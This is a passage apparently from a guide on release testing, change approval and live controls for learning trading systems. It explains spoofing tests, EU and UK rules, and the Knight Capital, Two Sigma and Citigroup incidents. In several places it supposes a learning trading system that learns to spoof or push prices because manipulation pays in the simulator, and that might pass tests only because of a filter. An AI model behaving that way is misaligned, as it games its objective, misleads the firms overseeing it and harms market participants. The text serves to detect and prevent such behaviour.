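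These statistics reveal little about how the simulated traders respond to a new order. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a plain recording passes such checks perfectly but doesn't react at all. They tested five neural networks that generate order-book messages one after another, much as a language model generates words. They added a series of purchases to the simulated market, then repeated the run with the purchases hidden from the network. The price moved at least three times as far when the purchases were visible to the network, so most of the movement was a learned reaction.

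The reaction was much too strong, though. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, it was 4 to 17 times the size seen in real markets. Real prices also reverse about a third of the move fairly soon after the buying stops, which none of the networks convincingly reproduced. A firm that used one of them could get false alarms about manipulation, or train a system that learns to push prices because doing so is profitable in the simulator. The researchers tested only orders that traded, so their results don't show how the networks would respond to a spoof.

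A simulator can also miss spoofing that uses false orders placed behind the best price. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes a simulator built from two years of data on four US shares. (Noble works at the trading firm Jump Trading.) The rate at which simulated orders arrive depends on the gap between the best bid and offer, and on the balance of shares at those two prices. That is sensible for testing ordinary strategies, but the false bid at $9.98 is one step below the best bid and changes neither number, so it has no effect on that rate. A system that had learned to place its false orders there would probably pass the test.

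Real data offer a rough benchmark for how prices react to unfilled orders. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) found that prices move in the expected direction, on average, after new limit orders and cancellations as well as after trades. The orders don't cause all of this movement, since the same news can prompt both the order and the price move. A firm can't measure the effect more cleanly by placing false orders in a real market, because that would be spoofing. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with weak, moderate and strong reactions, and to be suspicious of a system that passes only when reactions are weak.

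### A release test for a market maker

Suppose a firm wants to release a learning market maker for a $10 share. It normally bids for up to 300 shares and offers up to 300. The firm freezes the version it intends to release and puts it through six steps:

| Step | What the firm tries | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conformance with the exchange | 500 scripted exchanges of messages | Every position and open order is correct |
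| 2. Disorderly markets | A 10% fall in one minute, an empty order book, a trading halt, twice the peak message load | Position stays within 2,000 shares; all orders cancelled within 0.1 seconds of a stop command |
| 3. Corrupted or missing inputs | A lost message, a frozen feed, a bad tick of $1 | No new orders until the data are sound; no order more than 1% from the last verified price |
| 4. Scenarios in which manipulation would pay | 400 pairs of simulated days | Reactions to unfilled orders add less than 10% to profit |
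| 5. Comparison with the written specification | The order logs from step 4 | Large orders trade at least half as often as small ones at the same price; no unexplained run of cancellations after trades on the other side |
| 6. Small live trial | 20 days, at most 100 shares per order and a position of 500 | Share of orders that trade is within a fifth of the simulator's forecast; no unexplained surveillance alert |

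The thresholds are invented, and no rule prescribes them. The firm should set its own before it sees any results.

Step 1 catches mundane but expensive mistakes. For example, the system may send a request to cancel a bid for 300 shares just as somebody sells to it. If the system records the cancellation as successful, the firm owns 300 shares that are missing from the system's records. In step 2, an empty order book is a hard case for a market maker because its own bid may become the only price in the market. In step 3, the firm can reuse the errors it planted to test its data filters, this time checking the orders that result.

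For step 4, the firm starts the system in situations where manipulation would be profitable. The system might have 2,000 shares to sell while the simulated traders rely heavily on the order book, or it might hold a derivative that gains value if the share closes lower. The firm should also test every risk setting that traders will be allowed to choose, since a lighter penalty on inventory can make spoofing part of the best strategy. It should then repeat the runs with any filter on the system's actions switched off, to find out whether the system passes only because of the filter.

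### Comparing profit with and without reactions

The 10% criterion in step 4 depends on running each simulated day twice. In one run, the other traders can see the system's waiting orders. In the other they can't, although the exchange still matches those orders as usual. The results might look like this:

| System | Daily profit, orders visible | Daily profit, orders hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
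| New market maker | $1,050 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Honest market maker with fixed rules | $1,030 | $1,000 | $30 |
| Hand-written spoofer | $1,900 | $700 | $1,200 |

The spoofer tests the simulator. If it earned no more when its orders were visible than when they were hidden, the simulator couldn't reveal spoofing, and a pass by the new system wouldn't be evidence that it doesn't spoof. Byrd also began by checking that a hand-written spoofer could profit in the simulated market.

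The new system's $50 gain is 5% of its profit with hidden orders, but the firm must allow for luck. If the difference typically varies by $300 from one pair of days to the next, the firm can estimate the average to within about $29 from 400 pairs, at 95% confidence. The true figure is then probably below $80, and the system passes. With only 25 pairs, the margin would be about $118, and the firm couldn't rule out a gain well above the $100 limit.

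Rare spoofing can be hard to detect from an average. If a system gained $1,200 from spoofing on each of four days out of 400, the average would rise by only $12. Somebody should therefore read the order logs for the days with the largest differences.

A gain above 10% doesn't prove manipulation either, because honest waiting orders can also move prices. To help tell the difference, the firm can do a third set of runs that leaves the first 300 shares on each side visible, counted across all the system's orders, and hides only the excess. If most of the gain disappears, it came from orders beyond the system's normal size, and the firm should find out why the system placed them.

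To detect a system that manipulates with real trades, the firm needs test runs in which the other traders don't react to the system's trades, as with the hidden purchases in the experiment by Nigmatulin and colleagues, because hiding unfilled orders won't reveal this kind of manipulation.

Step 5 also requires a comparison with the honest market maker. A market maker often cancels its bid and enters a higher one after somebody buys from it, because the purchase suggests that the price is rising. Some cancellations after trades on the other side are therefore normal, and the firm should look for a cancellation rate well above the honest market maker's.

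The live trial caps orders at 100 shares, so 20 clean days are only weak evidence that the system wouldn't place a 2,400-share bid if it could. The trial is more useful for checking how accurately the simulator predicted real trading. If the simulator predicted that 10% of the system's orders would trade and only 4% do, the firm should doubt the results of step 4 too.

### What EU rules require

EU law requires several of these steps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading:

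| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Set out its test methods before a release or substantial update. They must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management authorises the release. |
| 6 | Test that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's matching system and data |
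| 7 | Test in an environment separate from live trading, and take full responsibility even if an exchange or vendor supplies it |
| 8 | Set limits before release on the number of instruments and exchanges, the positions, and the price, value and number of orders |
| 10 | Test every year at twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the past six months |

Under the European Commission's Article 10, a firm whose traffic peaked at 20,000 messages a second would test at 40,000. In the preamble, the Commission says firms should set cautious limits and watch an algorithm more closely at first, even if it has already worked well on another exchange. A related rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 10 Testing the members' algorithms to avoid disorderly trading conditions*, requires exchanges to offer a test environment and to make members certify that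 they have tested their algorithms.

Article 5 doesn't name manipulation. A system that spoofs without anyone intending it to is surely behaving in an unintended way, but a firm that tests only for crashes and runaway orders might miss it. ESMA's non-binding briefing (2026) says more explicitly that firms must test to avoid facilitating abusive practices. ESMA also concedes that doubling the trading volume in a test is harder than doubling the messages, and asks for reasonable assurance. Articles 5 to 8 don't require simulated traders that react to the system's orders, so a firm could apparently meet these duties with tests that would never reveal spoofing.

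### The UK review of 2025

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the British version of RTS 6, reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found that most complied with the conformance rules. Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely. The better firms tested against periods of severe market stress and quickly added new periods as they occurred. At some firms, compliance staff questioned developers in detail about how an algorithm would behave in the market.

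Other firms used unsophisticated simulations or too narrow a range of scenarios, and some had no written testing procedure. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The most relevant criticism is that some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only in surveillance after trading. The FCA wants firms to consider misconduct throughout development and testing. Its 2018 review had also asked for more attention to conduct risks, so the weakness had lasted at least seven years.

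The review gives few numbers, and it covers algorithms in general rather than learning systems. It also doesn't specify whether the firms' simulated traders react. If firms just replayed a stressful day, their tests would, like any other backtest, miss how other traders respond to the algorithm. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a question about its use of attestations (formal assurances from a firm), the FCA said it had demanded them from two firms.

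### What a passed test can miss

Real traders may not react as the simulated ones do, and this is the biggest doubt about the tests. They may learn to ignore a false order, or respond to something that no simulated trader looks at. Testers also have no agreed set of correct answers to check their results against. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent labels showing which behaviour was manipulation, and a firm that writes its own specification has the same problem.

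Testing can also miss behaviour that occurs only in rare situations. If a system spoofs on one day in a thousand, a test of 400 simulated days has only a 33% chance of including such a day. The firm would need about 3,000 simulated days without spoofing to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Starting the system in situations where spoofing would be profitable improves the odds of catching it, but only in the situations that testers thought to include.

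If engineers adjust the system after every failure until it passes, they may overfit it to the test scenarios, just as researchers can overfit a strategy to a backtest. This makes the test less informative. The firm can keep some scenarios secret from the engineers and use them only for the final release decision.

A system that keeps learning after release soon differs from the version the firm tested. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change. If the system updates overnight, the firm can rerun the scenarios most likely to prompt manipulation before the market opens. If it learns during the day, it may already have changed by the time the results arrive.

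## Approving changes, retraining and access

Retraining can change a system after its release test, so the firm has to decide which changes need another test. It also has to prevent anyone from using a new version to trade before it has made that decision.

### Records that let a firm rebuild a model

Under RTS 6, the European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading, a firm's records must show when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An entry that reads "retrained on November data", with a date and two names, would probably satisfy this rule, but nobody could rebuild the model from it. That takes a longer record:

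| What the firm saves | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data set as it stood on 30 November, with the settings of the bad-tick filter | The vendor may correct its history in December |
| Code | The exact version of the firm's own programs and of any outside software they use | An upgrade can change a feature slightly |
| Settings | The reward, the penalty on inventory, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | A lighter inventory penalty can make spoofing profitable |
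| Trained parameters | The file of numbers that the live system loads | Retraining may not reproduce them exactly |
| Tests and approval | Results, simulator version, approver, permitted markets | An approval for one version says nothing about the next |

For a trading agent built on a language model, the settings include the prompt and the vendor's version number.

The firm needs the file of trained parameters even if it has saved everything else, because retraining may not reproduce them exactly. Processors that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over a long training run. To check how closely a model rebuilt from the record matches the original, the firm can run both on the same recorded day and compare their orders.

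The approval should identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so the live system can block any file whose hash is not on the approved list.

The firm also needs a way to restore the previous version. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer systems throughout finance, and its detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, require firms to set out how they would abort a change or recover from a failed one. The firm should also rehearse this procedure, because restoring the old model file may not restore the old behaviour. For example, if the firm has since switched to a data vendor that quotes prices in cents, the old model would treat a $10 share as costing $1,000. Or if the new version has built up a position of 1,500 shares and the old one has a limit of 500, the old version might sell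 1,000 shares as soon as it starts.

### How Knight Capital revived old code

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an incomplete software update and a failed attempt to reverse it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop on its own.

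In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after it had filled what customers asked for. Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven working servers. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

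The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay a $12 million penalty, which was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm.

The SEC's order says that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the update could have prevented the accident. Knight had no such procedure for this system. A program could do the same check by comparing the hashes of the code on all eight servers and refusing to start if one differed. Knight's systems had even sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened that contained the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. (The firm also lacked limits that would have stopped the orders, which is a matter for the next section.)

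Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test to generate quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could make similar errors. Neither accident involved machine learning, but a learning system could make an error like the one in 2011 worse, because the test prices and the trades they caused might end up in its next training set.

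### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Knight's technician made a mistake. At the investment firm Two Sigma, according to US authorities, a researcher changed models on purpose.

The SEC's January 2025 order found that Two Sigma employees knew by March 2019 that many people at the firm could edit a database that stored parameters for live models. The firm did not address the problem until August 2023, and in the meantime a researcher altered more than a dozen models without authorisation. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, and repaid clients $165 million.

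Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025) reports that prosecutors accuse the researcher of making models appear to earn higher returns than they did in order to raise his own pay. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, puts the alleged gain at $23.5 million. A parallel SEC lawsuit dates the conduct from November 2021 to August 2023, so the firm had known about the weakness for more than two and a half years when the alleged conduct began. In September 2025 the criminal charges were unproven, and prosecutors described the researcher as a fugitive.

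The missing control was a restriction on who could change a live model's parameters. Code review would not have been enough, because somebody could change a number that the code loaded without changing the code itself. A hash check on the parameters would have caught the change, provided the researcher couldn't also edit the list of approved hashes.

### Who proposes, reviews, approves and deploys

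A firm could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | What that person must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The researcher who trained the model | Change anything in the live system |
| Review | A researcher whose pay does not depend on the model | Edit the version under review |
| Approve | A risk manager chosen by senior management | Train or alter the model |
| Deploy | An operations engineer | Release a file that lacks approval |

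The researcher who proposes a model usually wants it to go live, and may miss a mistake for the same reason they made it. So the reviewer should rebuild the model and rerun some of the tests instead of just reading the proposal. Deployment should also be kept separate, because otherwise the person who controls the live system can ignore everyone else's decision.

The EU's DORA rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and those who carry it out. Firms must also give each person only the access their job needs, avoid combinations of access rights that would let someone get around a control, and limit shared accounts so that they can tell who did what. They must protect their logs from tampering and, for systems that support critical or important functions, review access rights at least every six months. The rules on testing and maintaining software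 also apply, using a risk-based approach, to systems built or managed by staff outside the technology department, which presumably include many researchers' models.

Programs need restricted accounts too. An automatic retraining program should be able to save a candidate model but not release it, and an AI agent that writes trading code should be under the same restriction.

A firm with five employees may not have four suitable people for every change. The most important roles to keep separate are training the model and controlling access to the live system.

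Large firms, by contrast, have too many changes for a manager to review carefully. A firm that retrains 50 models every week produces 2,600 new versions a year, or about ten per working day, and a manager who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. Some of the British firms in the FCA's 2025 review required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. This prevents anyone from avoiding approval by calling a large change small, but it seems hard to sustain with frequent retraining. It would be better to let a program approve routine versions that stay within agreed limits and have the manager review the rest. Senior management would have to approve the limits, and researchers should not be able to edit them.

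Emergencies need their own procedure. The DORA rules allow emergency changes, which the firm must document and assess afterwards. But the firm should usually stop the system first, which requires no new code. Knight's engineers made matters worse by changing software while it was trading.

### Which changes need new tests

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, counts a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining or modifying a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed or an outside supplier, moving into a new market, or changing an alert or a kill switch.

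A change to the data feed is easy to overlook because the model's file stays the same. Suppose the old feed included every waiting order and the new one leaves out orders for fewer than 100 shares. If small investors are mostly buying, the percentage of buy orders in the feed will drop on the day of the switch, and the model may start to sell even though nothing in the market has changed.

National supervisors don't have to follow ESMA's briefing or explain why they haven't, but the rules it interprets are binding. RTS 6 requires a review before any material change to the live system, with more scrutiny for bigger changes. The briefing leaves open whether every retraining counts as material, since it only suggests that firms consider new tests.

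That flexibility is sensible. Running the full set of release tests 2,600 times a year would be expensive, and most of the runs would show nothing. But the firm should write down its answer before researchers start to argue about individual cases, perhaps like this:

| Change | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining with the same code and settings | Compares the new version's orders with those of earlier versions |
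| Retraining that changes behaviour beyond a set limit; a new feature or data feed | Repeats the affected tests and the scenarios in which manipulation would pay |
| A new reward, new types of order or a new market | Runs the full release test |

Most of the ten firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change, although some had not documented one properly. Some firms also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which is useful because nobody had tested those changes.

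### Small changes that add up

A firm that checks only one retraining at a time can miss the gradual drift that ESMA warns about. Suppose it requires new tests if a model's average order grows by more than 10%, and it compares each version with the one before. The average order starts at 300 shares and grows by 3% at each of 20 retrainings. Every version passes, but the total growth is

$$1.03^{20}-1\approx 0.81$$

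or 81%, and the average order is now 542 shares. With weekly retraining, this takes less than five months.

The firm should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that went through the full tests. The growth would then exceed 10% at the fourth retraining, reaching 12.6%. Comparing each new version with the latest one is still useful because it catches sudden errors, such as a training run on a broken data set.

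If the changes were random, with order size equally likely to rise or fall by 3% at each retraining, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical difference after 20 retrainings would be only about 13%. Steady growth requires a cause that acts in the same direction each time, such as a model learning from price moves that its own orders caused.

Signs of manipulation can drift in the same way. The release test in the previous section required a system's large orders to trade at least half as often as its small ones. Suppose this ratio was 90% when the system passed, and each retraining lowers it by 3% of its current value. After 20 retrainings the ratio would be 49% and the system would fail the test, although no single change looked alarming.

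Running both versions on the same recorded days and in the same simulated scenarios is better than comparing live averages, since orders may grow just because the market is busier. The firm should compare several measures, including cancellations and positions, because a system can change its tactics without changing its average order size. Only a full test should create a new reference version. If a researcher can reset the comparison by declaring the current version normal, it will no longer count earlier drift.

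When a system learns during the day, there is no time to approve each new version. The firm can instead approve the learning method and the range within which the parameters may move, save copies of the model at regular intervals, and freeze it when it reaches the edge of the range. This gives up some of the benefit of continuous learning. It also doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay within limits, because a small change in a neural network's parameters can have a large effect on its orders.

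### Who answers for the system

The chapter of RTS 6 on *General Organisational Requirements* requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with the people who know the technical details. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

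A compliance officer could reasonably be expected to know what a model is rewarded for, what data it uses, which orders it can place and how it behaved in tests. That is enough to ask why a system meant to sell shares can also place large buy orders. Requiring an explanation of every number in a neural network would rule out much of what firms already use, because nobody can give one.

The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge, but at others they knew too little to challenge how algorithms traded. Some firms' self-assessments left out compliance training.

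The European Commission's rules require firms to carry out the self-assessment every year. The risk management function reviews the firm's algorithms, approval process, business continuity plans and legal compliance, and writes a validation report. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article, and asks national supervisors to examine how the self-assessment deals with AI. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide to the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms to address AI specifically in the self-assessment.

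A model that the firm retrains weekly goes through about 52 versions between annual reports, so validating only the current one makes little sense. Reviewers can instead check whether the approval process worked all year. They should start from what ran in the live system and look for the matching approvals. If they start from the approvals, they will miss any unauthorised change, because it has no approval to check.

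ESMA says that an investment firm that buys a model from a vendor stays fully responsible for it and must understand and control what it uses. The firm's contract with the vendor should give it access to data and test records, and let it suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. If the vendor is outside the EU and isn't authorised there, the EU firm is solely responsible. The FCA found that some firms using outside algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed them.

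Vendors have a reason to keep their methods secret, but the contract can at least require them to give notice of every update and keep the old version available while the firm tests the new one. These terms matter most for a language model that the vendor hosts.

### EU, UK and US rules compared

The EU's AI Act adds few duties for most trading firms. It does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so trading systems avoid its strictest duties for permitted uses, such as a formal assessment before release. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Transparency duties can still apply to systems meant to deal directly with people, such as a chatbot that takes clients' orders. The duties to test, approve and record changes come mainly from RTS 6, which does not mention AI, and from DORA.

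Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, but DORA and ESMA's briefing do not bind British firms. The main differences from the US show up in the rule that the SEC applied to Knight:

| | UK version of RTS 6 | US Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Investment firms that use algorithmic trading | Brokers and dealers with direct access to markets |
| Changes to software | A designated person authorises substantial updates; the firm records who made and approved each material change | Controls must be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access |
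| Annual check | Validation report, approved by senior management | Review of the controls, certified by the chief executive |

The British rules list specific steps, so a supervisor can fault a firm for skipping one before anything goes wrong. The American rule leaves more to the firm's judgement. The SEC still found that it covered the way Knight installed software, but only after Knight's loss. Two Sigma's case came under the laws for investment advisers instead, so an American firm's duties also depend on what kind of firm it is.

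British rules on individual accountability may change. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports on a proposal to let firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments instead of seeking its approval first, which lawyers fear could let in unsuitable people. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers also expect the regulator to act on failings in the use of AI that it found at more than 200 financial companies, though the failings concern finance in general.

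The American requirement for a chief executive's signature did not help at Knight. In March 2012, five months before the accident, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls did comply. The chief executive didn't notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed off on a report with a similar mistake.

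## Limiting orders and stopping the system in live trading

An approved system can still send a bad order, because a data feed may fail or the market may behave in a way that no test covered. Pre-trade controls, the last automatic checks before the exchange, compare each order with fixed limits, regardless of the forecast that led to it.

### The five EU controls

ESMA lists five pre-trade controls that RTS 6 requires, and expects firms to set them for each instrument. For the market maker in the release test, which normally bids for up to 300 shares of a $10 stock, they might look like this (the limits are invented):

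| Control | Limit | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 2% from the last verified price | A bid at $11 |
| Maximum order value | $30,000 | A $100,000 order |
| Maximum order volume | 3,000 shares | An order for 30,000 shares |
| Message limit | 50 messages a second | A loop that keeps entering and cancelling one order |
| Limit on repeated execution | 20 trades a minute | A system that buys again after every purchase |

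The firm needs limits on both value and volume, even though 3,000 shares at $10 are worth $30,000, because the value check relies on a price that could be wrong. If the firm's data wrongly show $1, an order for 30,000 shares appears to be worth $30,000, and only the volume limit stops it. A volume limit alone would not be enough if the firm applied the same one to every share, because 3,000 of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares cost about $1.9 billion in June 2024.

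A price collar also depends on its reference price. If the reference is the latest trade, a runaway system can move the collar with its own trades. Twenty purchases that each raise the price by 1% could all pass a 2% collar, but together they raise the price by 22%. RTS 6 therefore requires collars to work over a period of time as well as order by order. A reference price that updates more slowly reduces the problem, but in a real crash the collar may then stop the firm from selling at the market price.

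The message limit should leave room for cancellations, or a busy system could be unable to withdraw outdated bids. When a system reaches the limit on repeated execution, RTS 6 requires the firm to disable it until a designated person turns it back on.

ESMA says that these controls must cover every order, including a market maker's quotes, and that a firm shouldn't rely only on the exchange's own checks. It also wants firms to set the limits with the full range of signals that an AI model might produce in mind. This is hard because a learned model's largest order so far is a poor guide to the size of its next one, whereas an engineer can often work out a hand-written program's largest possible order by reading its code.

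The US Market Access Rule overlaps with this list. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier ones. They must also block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. RTS 6 also requires limits on market and credit risk. Knight Capital had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected its unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

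### Hard blocks, soft blocks and split orders

ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, which have lower thresholds and which a trader can override after a warning. Traders must not be able to get round a hard block by editing the limit or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

Soft blocks make less sense for a system that sends orders by itself, because they do nothing if the program overrides every warning automatically. A firm could instead make the program wait, or cut the order to its normal size, while the warning goes to the staff who monitor trading.

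Limits on single orders also fail when a program splits a large order into pieces. If a mistake over units turns an order for 3,000 shares into one for 300,000, the program can buy them all in 1,000 pieces of 300 shares, each far below the volume limit. ESMA expects firms to check both the original order and the pieces, and to keep a running total so that a program stuck in a loop can't buy more than the original order called for. Power Peg, the old code that ruined Knight, had lost this kind of counter.

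### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London securities firm had both kinds of block, and a single typing mistake still got past them. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created this:

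| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

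The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that was calculated from the previous day's index level, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which matched the 58 million the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The hard blocks applied to individual stocks, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. Most of the warnings were soft ones about orders above $50 million or 30% of a stock's average daily volume, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The whole basket also had a soft block at $100 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount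 because of the missing data. A final box showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident, set at $4 billion. That is still 69 times the intended order, so Citigroup's reduction of the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million also matters.

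The sales began at 8:56, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. One control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved 15% since the order began. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. Its stand-ins did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders while they checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed the stand-ins at 9:31. The trader had already noticed a strange position and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10.

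Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, notes that this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. On another desk, traders had changed a size limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

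ESMA reviewed European firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 because of the crash on Nordic exchanges in 2022. It found that most firms had built in such controls but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

Citigroup's limit on the whole basket triggered without the market data, but only as a warning that the trader could override. The case did not involve machine learning, but a learning system depends on data feeds even more than the trader did, so a control that needs market data should block orders whenever the data are missing.

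### When live data look wrong

The simplest live check is an alarm for a stale feed, one that has stopped updating. It is hard to tell a broken feed from a quiet market. If messages about a share arrive at random at an average of ten a second, a silence of more than one second will occur about 11 times in a trading day of six and a half hours, and one of more than two seconds about once in eight years. Real messages come in bursts, so a firm should set each share's threshold from the firm's own records.

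When a share trades only every few minutes, a lack of updates is weak evidence that its data feed has failed. The firm can check whether other shares on the same feed are still updating, but this would not have caught the fault at IEX, where only symbols from A to D froze. Comparing prices with a second feed is better. Small disagreements between two feeds are normal because one is usually faster, so the alarm should sound only if the gap lasts longer than, say, the usual delay. Because a firm with only two feeds can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong, it can add a third and use the middle price.

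Data can also be correct but unlike anything the model saw in training. A firm can record the range of each feature in the training data and flag live values outside it. With 100 independent features, each of which leaves its range one time in a thousand, at least one will be outside about 10% of the time, so the ranges have to be generous. They also miss strange combinations. Suppose two features, $x$ and $y$, have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, and the firm measures both in standard deviations from their averages. A common measure of how unusual a pair of values is (the Mahalanobis distance) is

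$$d=\sqrt{\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If both features are two standard deviations above average, $d$ is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is two above and the other is two below, $d$ is 8.9, although each value alone is no more unusual than in the first case.

After an alarm, the firm can stop the system, reduce the size of its orders or switch to a simpler model. When the data may be false, stopping is usually cheap. The market maker in the release test earned about $1,050 a day, or $27 in ten minutes. If its feed has frozen at $10 while the share has fallen to $9, the first seller to take its 300-share bid costs it about $300. A ten-minute halt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the feed has failed in this way is above

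$$\frac{27}{27+300}\approx 8\%$$

Trading in smaller sizes makes sense when data are unfamiliar but probably true, such as a negative oil price. It limits the loss while people find out what is happening. Switching to a simpler model helps only if that model doesn't rely on the suspect inputs. It might use only the best bid and offer, and quote ten cents from the market price instead of one. The firm has to test this fallback as thoroughly as the main model, because the fallback will trade mostly on bad days.

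### What a kill switch has to do

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders, at any or all exchanges, in an emergency. ESMA describes responses that target one algorithm in one instrument or market, so a firm can stop a faulty system without shutting down the rest.

A kill switch should block new orders before it cancels existing ones. Otherwise the trading system may replace the orders as they are cancelled. The switch also has to stop orders that have not yet reached the exchange, such as the remaining pieces of a large order, and it should run on separate equipment so that it still works if the trading system crashes. The firm then needs confirmation from each exchange, because some orders will trade before the cancellations arrive. The Citigroup trader noticed the strange position at 9:07 and finished cancelling three and a half minutes later. At the average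 pace of the sales, the firm sold about another $350 million in that time.

Cancelling orders leaves the firm holding its existing positions. Suppose the market maker owns 2,000 shares when somebody stops it, and buyers want 300 shares at $9.99 and 300 more at each cent below. Selling all the shares at once would bring in $77 less than selling them at $10.00. If one-minute returns have a standard deviation of 0.05%, as in the earlier data example, the shares' value typically rises or falls by about $77 over an hour, but the average change is zero. Selling slowly is therefore better here, unless the price is collapsing or the position is large enough to threaten the firm.

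It also seems unwise to let the kill switch sell automatically. If the fault is in the firm's records, the switch may sell shares the firm doesn't own. Someone outside the trading desk should be able to press the switch, since the person whose profits depend on the system will be tempted to leave it running. ESMA requires a second group to monitor trading independently of the trader, and does not count the head of the trader's desk as independent.

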